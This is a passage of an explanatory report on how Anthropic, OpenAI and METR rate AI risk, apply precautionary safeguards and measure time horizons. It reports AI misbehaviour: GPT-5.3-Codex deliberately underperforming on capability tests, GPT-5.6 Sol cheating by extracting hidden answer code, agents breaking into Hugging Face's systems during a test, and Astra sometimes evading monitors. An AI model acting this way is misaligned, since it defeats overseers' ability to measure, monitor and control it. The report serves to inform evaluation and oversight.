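Finally, risks of different kinds add up. Besides the three kinds of misalignment, Anthropic's total has to include harm through routes it did not think of and harm from misalignment that someone deliberately caused. If each of these five risks were 0.5%, the total would be about 2.5%, so the total may not be "low" even if each part is.

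Mowshowitz argued that the overall rating had to be at least "low" because Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. On his reading, the arguments supported "very low" only for misalignment that arises naturally and acts through the eight routes Anthropic examined. He agreed with the final rating of "low", and wrote that he would have wanted it even if he had accepted every claim, because so much about the analysis was uncertain.

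### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments repeatedly since the pilot. It has agreed with the overall ratings but has often criticized the reasoning behind them.

Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Bowman and colleagues report that METR and an internal review team both endorsed the "very low" rating but questioned some of the arguments and evidence.

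In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most about how well the alignment assessment could detect misaligned behaviour. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there might be more.

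METR also said it would have been less sure of its conclusion had the public not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. The lack of such demonstrations is useful evidence, because with so many people trying out a model, a dramatic ability would probably come to light quickly. But quiet interference in a company's research might go unnoticed for much longer.

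Later events showed the limits of this evidence, since incidents can happen without being noticed. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across test runs that its earlier search had missed. Those runs led it to the fourth security incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Nobody had found the incident when METR wrote its review. It took place in a test, not in public use, and caused no catastrophe, so it doesn't show that "very low" was wrong.

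METR was more critical of the section on automated research in the February company-wide report, where Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size and framing, and thought the answer options were too coarse. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

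A small survey can produce a unanimous answer even when a substantial minority of the staff disagrees. To use invented numbers, suppose 18% of all staff thought a model could replace a junior researcher. A sample of 15 employees would still produce no "yes" answers about one time in 20. Each answer also counts for more in a small sample, which matters because METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

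METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation. Models could greatly speed up research before they could do all of it, and that speedup could contribute to the same danger. A survey in which no one was ready to hand over their whole job would not show whether the work was already going much faster.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 had since added evidence, and because no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. In the updated review of May 2026, METR still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. A poorly supported rating can still be right, but readers have to trust it or, like METR, find better evidence themselves.

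METR published two reviews of the August report. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues examined the misalignment section. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz wrote that they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They had begun it under older access terms, before Anthropic announced fuller access for outside evaluators.

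For the November review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

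Anthropic had reached a different conclusion from METR about the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the company's view that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Their disagreement about the threshold may matter more than their agreement about the rating, because crossing a threshold can require new precautions even if everyone still calls the risk "low".

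### What the new rating changed

Axios reported on the day the August report came out that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. The possible exception was Model 2, which Anthropic described as a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks but had no current plans to release.

Accounts of the reason for the decision differ. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes it to increased concern about misalignment and cybersecurity. The OECD labels that summary as AI-generated. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory models that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Anthropic's statement is better evidence of its stated reason than an automated summary, but it doesn't rule out other motives.

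Mowshowitz considered whether Model 2 might be specialised for Anthropic's internal work, or whether the company might think it too dangerous to release or worry that releasing it would help competitors. The test results he cites fit the first explanation fairly well. On a test of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of ability it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

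Even if Anthropic kept Model 2 inside the company because of risk, doing so would have done little to reduce the risk whose rating it had just raised. Anthropic judged that customers' use of its models was less likely to cause catastrophic harm than its own use. According to Axios, its staff were already using Model 2 "heavily" for coding, for tasks it carries out with some independence and for generating data. A response to the new rating would have restricted that internal use or strengthened the checks on it.

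The incidents behind the rating led Anthropic to act. After finding the fourth, it widened its search from roughly 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. This was a sensible response to uncertainty because it tested whether the known incidents were the only ones. But Anthropic would have had reason to search whether it called the risk "low" or "very low", so the search is poor evidence that the change of wording mattered.

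Writing the reports has had a clearer effect than the rating has. Bowman and colleagues say the pilot and its reviews led Anthropic to revise its threat models substantially. The work also supported changes to how the company trains its AI models, meant to make their written reasoning reflect their behavior more faithfully. Anthropic made those changes while it still rated the risk "very low".

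## "Cannot rule out": doubt as a reason for safeguards

Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" had few visible consequences. Doubt has had clearer effects when a developer decided in advance how to respond to a danger it could not rule out. In four cases between May 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI put stronger safeguards on a model without establishing that the model needed them.

### How the trigger works

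OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the "Critical" threshold would create an unprecedented kind of threat. High models need safeguards before release, while Critical models also need them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

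OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand what score on each would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, reviews the results and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

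Evaluation results are often unclear. Anthropic observed in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether it has crossed. As Anthropic explained in May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections for a model that had reached a threshold, and also for one that Anthropic had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. OpenAI's framework is less explicit. It provides for work on safeguards to begin once a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold, but the outcomes it lists for a review are that the model has crossed, that it hasn't, or that more research is needed. In practice, OpenAI has chosen to treat a model as High when it is unsure whether the model has crossed the threshold.

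The alternative is to wait for positive evidence of danger. To see the difference, suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 100 have some dangerous ability:

| Test result | Models with the ability | Models without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the threshold | 5 | 700 |
| Unclear | 55 | 195 |
| Clearly above the threshold | 40 | 5 |

If developers wait for clear evidence, they put safeguards on 40 of the 100 dangerous models and on 5 harmless ones. If they add safeguards whenever they can't rule the ability out, they cover 95 of the dangerous models but also 200 harmless ones. The two policies differ only on the 250 unclear models, 22% of which are dangerous. Under the cost–loss rule, safeguards on those models are worthwhile if they cost less than 22% of the loss they would prevent. With better or worse tests, the share could be 2% or 60%, and developers would still say of each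 unclear model that they could not rule out the danger.

The burden of proof also affects how much developers gain from good tests. A company that adds safeguards only on clear evidence of danger can avoid them by testing badly. If it has to rule danger out instead, better tests help it by showing that more of its harmless models don't need safeguards. But it may also be tempted to declare a model safe on thin evidence.

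These are the four cases:

| Date | Model | Ability in doubt | Developer's wording | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Helping people with basic training to make weapons of mass destruction | "could not rule out the need" | Filters and tighter security |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Helping a novice cause severe biological harm | no "definitive evidence" | Refusals, monitoring and expert review |
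| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Automating cyberattacks | "cannot rule out the possibility" | Monitoring, and identity checks for some users |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Attacking well-protected systems by itself | "cannot rule out" | Paused work, then restricted access |

### Weapons: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", and said it was still evaluating whether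 its ordinary protections would have been enough.

Anthropic added substantial safeguards for Opus 4. Classifiers checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of material about biological weapons, and Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around them. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights. Anthropic accepted that the safeguards would moderately increase computing costs and wrongly block some requests. It reserved the right to remove them if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

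It is less clear that the tests of Opus 4 caused this. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that the model needed the safeguards. It wanted them ready before they became compulsory, and it wanted practice in running them. An earlier caveat may therefore have had more influence. When it released Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic acknowledged a "very real possibility" that models in the near future would need the protections, and that warning gave it time to build them.

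Applying a safeguard also doesn't guarantee that it works everywhere. Anthropic later discovered that its bioweapon filters had an eleven-month gap in chats with contractors. The gap began in the month ASL-3 launched.

OpenAI faced a similar question two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can use websites, files and other applications for a user. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and flagging suspicious ones for experts to review. An OpenAI staff member quoted in Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without these safeguards. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce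 the threat from weapons of mass destruction, praised the decision as the kind of precaution other developers should copy.

Anthropic's "we could not rule it out" means that proof of safety is missing, while OpenAI's "we do not have definitive evidence" means that proof of danger is missing. Both can describe the same test results, but someone who reads only OpenAI's phrase could easily take it as reassurance, even though OpenAI was using it to explain why it had added safeguards.

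The precaution soon became routine. OpenAI gave the same explanation, in nearly the same words, for GPT-5 in August 2025, and by February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". This is a sensible default, because keeping an existing safeguard is much easier than building one. But readers can learn little from the designation about how dangerous any particular new model is.

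### Cyberattacks: GPT-5.3-Codex

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI explains that every severe incident it studied had required three skills. It uses one test for each:

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
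|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level hacking puzzles | Level with its successor | Level with its predecessor |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench: real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Running an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range: simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI calls the pass marks on these tests "canary thresholds". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all of them, but OpenAI considers this "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The puzzles have scripted solutions, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. Earlier models had failed at least one test, so OpenAI could say on that basis that they were below High. It could no longer say this of GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed all three, but the results did not show that the model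 had reached High.

The difference behind the two models' designations may have been small. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, and if OpenAI judged consistency by CVE-Bench alone, the difference was three percentage points. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so three points is about three of 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. The gain on the Cyber Range is harder to dismiss, although a model needs only one success in 16 trials to pass a scenario there.

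Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at its network-attack challenges, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the model solved none of Irregular's challenges that tested planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's doubt therefore seems genuine, since a careful reader could have argued for either side from these results.

The designation led OpenAI to watch users more closely, but OpenAI still released the model. It monitored conversations automatically and issued strikes against accounts that misused the model. It could also route risky requests to a weaker model, and it required people who often used the riskier abilities to verify their identity. Everyone else who logged in had those abilities by default.

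Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out the doubt when he announced the model. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he called it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. The omission made the model sound more capable and more dangerous, whereas leaving out a caveat usually makes a product sound safer.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it said the model did not reach High in cybersecurity, but that it expected models to do so "in the near future". It first designated a model High in cybersecurity three months later, which fits the forecast, though a precautionary designation cannot fully confirm it.

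### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

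OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it said a significant number of Astra's training and testing workloads were still on hold. It had also begun to monitor every use of Astra with tools, having previously required this only for training and evaluation. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

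Doubt about Astra did not cause every delay that summer. OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) links that pause to an incident that did not involve Astra, in which AI agents taking one of OpenAI's security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The pause on non-compliant work and the wider monitoring are better evidence that a caveat changed what the company did, because OpenAI had written its policy beforehand and cited the 7 August finding when it acted.

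OpenAI resolved the doubt within 25 days, saying on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

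Two days later OpenAI released the model. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before tightening its controls, it would have run a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

The pause was narrower than the framework might suggest. The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for a Critical model. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Work that met the new security requirements continued. OpenAI could reasonably argue that setting those requirements ended the halt for this work, or that a halt applies only to a model that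 has definitely crossed the threshold. In both cases, the decision depended on how OpenAI interpreted its own rule.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, its most serious category. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI was still working out what Critical required when a model might already have reached it.

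Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was dangerous without safeguards, its case for release depended on how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An 8.5% failure rate would be far too high if refusals were the only defence, since an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore added filters and monitoring.

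The monitors have weaknesses too. They rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. However, OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions. It judged that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but that phrase, like "very low", is hard to express as a number.

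### Claims to have ruled a danger out

In the same card, OpenAI could not rule out High for cybersecurity but did rule it out for AI self-improvement, where the threshold is the ability of a strong mid-career research engineer. GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as its predecessors on one test, a set of programming tasks from inside OpenAI. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on the other, a set of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day.

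A comparison with an older model is reassuring only if the older model was well below the threshold. The number of attempts allowed also affects the score. The model had one attempt at each research problem but 16 at each Cyber Range scenario. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Allowing more attempts is the more cautious choice when a developer wants to rule out an ability, unless users couldn't tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

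Developers' reports in 2025 often gave strong results and a reassuring conclusion but did little to explain how one led to the other. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on most of the biology tests it reported, but OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of its threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help with the hardest stages of making a weapon, but the results it published came from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was below Anthropic's threshold. In all three cases, readers could not tell what result would have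 changed the developer's conclusion.

A low score may also reflect a poor test. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of automated AI research, then raised it to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the success rate on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If that bound is already close to the threshold, a developer has a poor basis for ruling out the danger.

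Models may also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did so on questions testing its abilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release in its written reasoning. OpenAI counts a refusal to answer a biology question as a success when judging a model's abilities, so that refusals can't make the model look less capable. It can't make the same correction for a wrong answer unless it knows the model was holding back.

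The GPT-5.3-Codex card explains its cybersecurity reasoning better than most of the 2025 reports. OpenAI says which skills matter, what each test misses and why earlier models fell short. But the text gives no pass marks, so readers can't check how close those models came.

OpenAI withheld parts of its internal report on cyber safeguards because attackers might find them useful, and Anthropic gave few details of the weapons scenarios that worried it most. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep attack methods secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold pass marks, from which an attacker would learn very little. Claims about security are even harder to check. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent*, written soon after that product's release, argued that a claim to have met OpenAI's High security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

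### What audits of the claims found

*From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule's paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. Of these, 38.1% were well supported (interval 33.5% to 42.8%) and 20.1% had no support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% without any support.

These figures are weak evidence about the four cases above. The claims Mahule studied came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers of all sizes publish models, and from 24 reports on HELM, a public set of benchmarks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's longest system cards contain far more evidence than a typical Hugging Face card. A poorly supported claim can also be true, as METR's reviews of Anthropic showed.

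In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues derived 22 requirements from 74 claims in the GPT-5 card. Two of them identified the claims and worked out what requirement each was supposed to satisfy, and a third expert joined them to settle disagreements. OpenAI had stated few of the requirements outright. Some made sense only alongside the Preparedness Framework, so an auditor would need both documents to judge whether GPT-5 met them.

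Of the 74 claims, 29 (39%) concerned the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, and only one concerned fairness. Khuu and colleagues worry that this imbalance leaves other requirements with little public evidence. But OpenAI had just applied its precautionary designation in biology, and it makes sense to gather the most evidence about the most severe risk. Their complaint about vagueness is stronger. One requirement, on users' emotional dependence on the model, amounted to a promise of further research, and no test result could show whether GPT-5 had met it.

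### The company writes the rule

A weak safety policy weakens any rule in it that triggers safeguards in case of doubt. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

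The scores depend on a demanding standard, and one of its creators helped apply it. They measure what companies have written down, and companies may do more or less than that. For example, OpenAI repeatedly treated models as High when it was in doubt, though its framework did not spell out that it would.

The wording of the policies is a more serious problem than the low totals. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A critic of OpenAI's 2025 revision wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear" how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide. If a company can't rule out a danger and hasn't defined an adequate safeguard, it can satisfy its own rule with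 almost any safeguard.

Companies can also change the rule. In December 2023, OpenAI called the first version of its framework a "living document" (*Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, 2023). According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but the April 2025 version allowed it to release high-risk models with suitable safeguards. The two versions are hard to compare directly because the new one separates a model's abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in its decisions.

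The same revision lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI argues that its own precautions would then do less to reduce the overall risk. It would have to confirm what the competitor had done, publicly announce that it was relaxing its safeguards, judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

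Anthropic has revised its commitments too. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, the next level of protection, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, but its policy at the time did not publicly define that level. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. That reply explains why Anthropic did not consider itself bound by the promise, but it doesn't help outsiders check whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4.

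Anthropic made a larger change in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. When it launched Opus 4, Anthropic had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new version removed the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. It relied on published safety roadmaps and on risk reports like those that rated misalignment risk "very low" and then "low". Semafor reported that Anthropic eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

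The argument for such a condition is that a company that pauses alone gives up its position while close competitors keep building the same abilities. The argument against it is that if every company in a close race reasons this way, none will pause. Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measured their risks against one another's.

The earlier commitment required Anthropic to stop if it could neither rule out a catastrophic ability nor build adequate safeguards against it. In version 3, Anthropic's response to the same doubt also depends on how far ahead it believes it is.

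## METR's time horizons: a widely cited measure with wide error bars

Safety policies like OpenAI's and Anthropic's depend on judging what a model can do. The best-known attempt to express that as a single number is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. The interval is more informative than a phrase like "very low", but it covers only some of the ways the estimate could be wrong.

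### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person took one hour and another took four, it would be a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

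By March 2026 the suite had about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long. A model usually attempts each task six to eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to:

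p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is always 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If the curve's slope, β, is 1, the model's 80% horizon is 4 hours. If β is 0.5, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon is only 1 hour. In practice, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. Someone who wants to delegate work without checking it needs the 80% figure, or a stricter one. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

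A model can consistently pass some tasks at the length of its 50% horizon and consistently fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its chart, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so it doesn't measure how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

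METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, a way of estimating how much a result depends on the particular data collected. The suite has about 80 families of similar tasks. METR draws families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks from each family and recorded attempts at each task, and refits the curve. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval.

### What the interval covers

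The bootstrap covers sampling error, since other tasks of the same kind, or other attempts at them, could have given a different result. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so it gave little evidence of where a very capable model's success rate dropped to 50%. "At least" refers to this limit of the suite, and the horizon could still be below 16 hours, since the interval starts at 8.5.

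Modelling choices add uncertainty that the interval leaves out. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a term that penalised steep curves, which made every fit slightly too shallow. Removing the term reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable curves and found that some reduced the horizons by up to 35%.

Failing easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened its curve and raised the 50% point. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

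The measurements of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Because of this noise, many of the tasks that appear longest probably have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One correction suggests those horizons should be about 30% lower, but METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

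METR found that other reasonable modelling choices generally left the estimates inside the published intervals. The intervals are wide enough to contain these alternatives, even though METR did not include modelling choices when calculating them. Most of the alternatives lower the 50% estimate. Cutting a 12-hour estimate by 35% and then by 30% would leave about 5.5 hours, close to the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, although the two corrections may partly overlap.

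Scoring rules made the largest difference. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR normally counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reported that leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

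Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for work it didn't do, and leaving it out removes much of the evidence about long tasks. Even the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours excludes the 11.3-hour estimate from METR's usual rule.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Size | Covered by the interval? |
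|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks and attempts | Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | Yes |
| Penalty on steep curves | Recent models, corrected in March 2026 | Up to 20% lower | No |
| Shape of the curve | Recent models | Up to 35% lower | No |
| Errors in human times | Strongest models | Perhaps 30% lower | No |
| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | No |

### Values published since September 2026

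METR had known for months that it needed harder tasks. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described its task suite as "nearly saturated". In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five other tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

METR published new time horizons on 20 November in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the strongest recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

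The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks should help METR measure strong models, but a time horizon of a work week on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how well a model would do a week of work that depends on judgement.

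### From a time horizon to a forecast

Small differences in the growth rate matter more to a forecast than most errors in the starting value. In January, METR (2026) released a larger version of its task suite and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

A time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would grow to about 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work, by December 2027 if it doubled every 89 days. If it doubled every 196 days, it would reach about 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. These calculations assume that the trend continues unchanged, so they are not predictions.

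The November figures fall in between. A time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, would reach about 720 hours by December 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months.

If the horizon doubles every 89 days, a 20% error in its starting value shifts the projected date of any later milestone by about a month. The width of the Mythos interval, from 8.5 to 55 hours, corresponds to a shift of about eight months. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours for Sol corresponds to more than a year.

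This uncertainty matters little for Anthropic's conditional forecast of weeks-long tasks in 2027. Starting at the bottom of the Mythos interval and using the slower doubling time still gives about 80 hours by December, or two working weeks. The larger uncertainties are whether the trend will hold and whether 50% success is good enough. A claim that AI systems would handle a year's work by then would depend heavily on the choice of doubling time.

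### What a time horizon leaves out

METR warns that the people it times know little about the project behind each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions, no need to cooperate with other people, and answers that a computer can check. METR has found that models do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole rather than by automated checks.

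METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a 12-hour horizon for software is very weak evidence of ability at other work, such as negotiating a contract.

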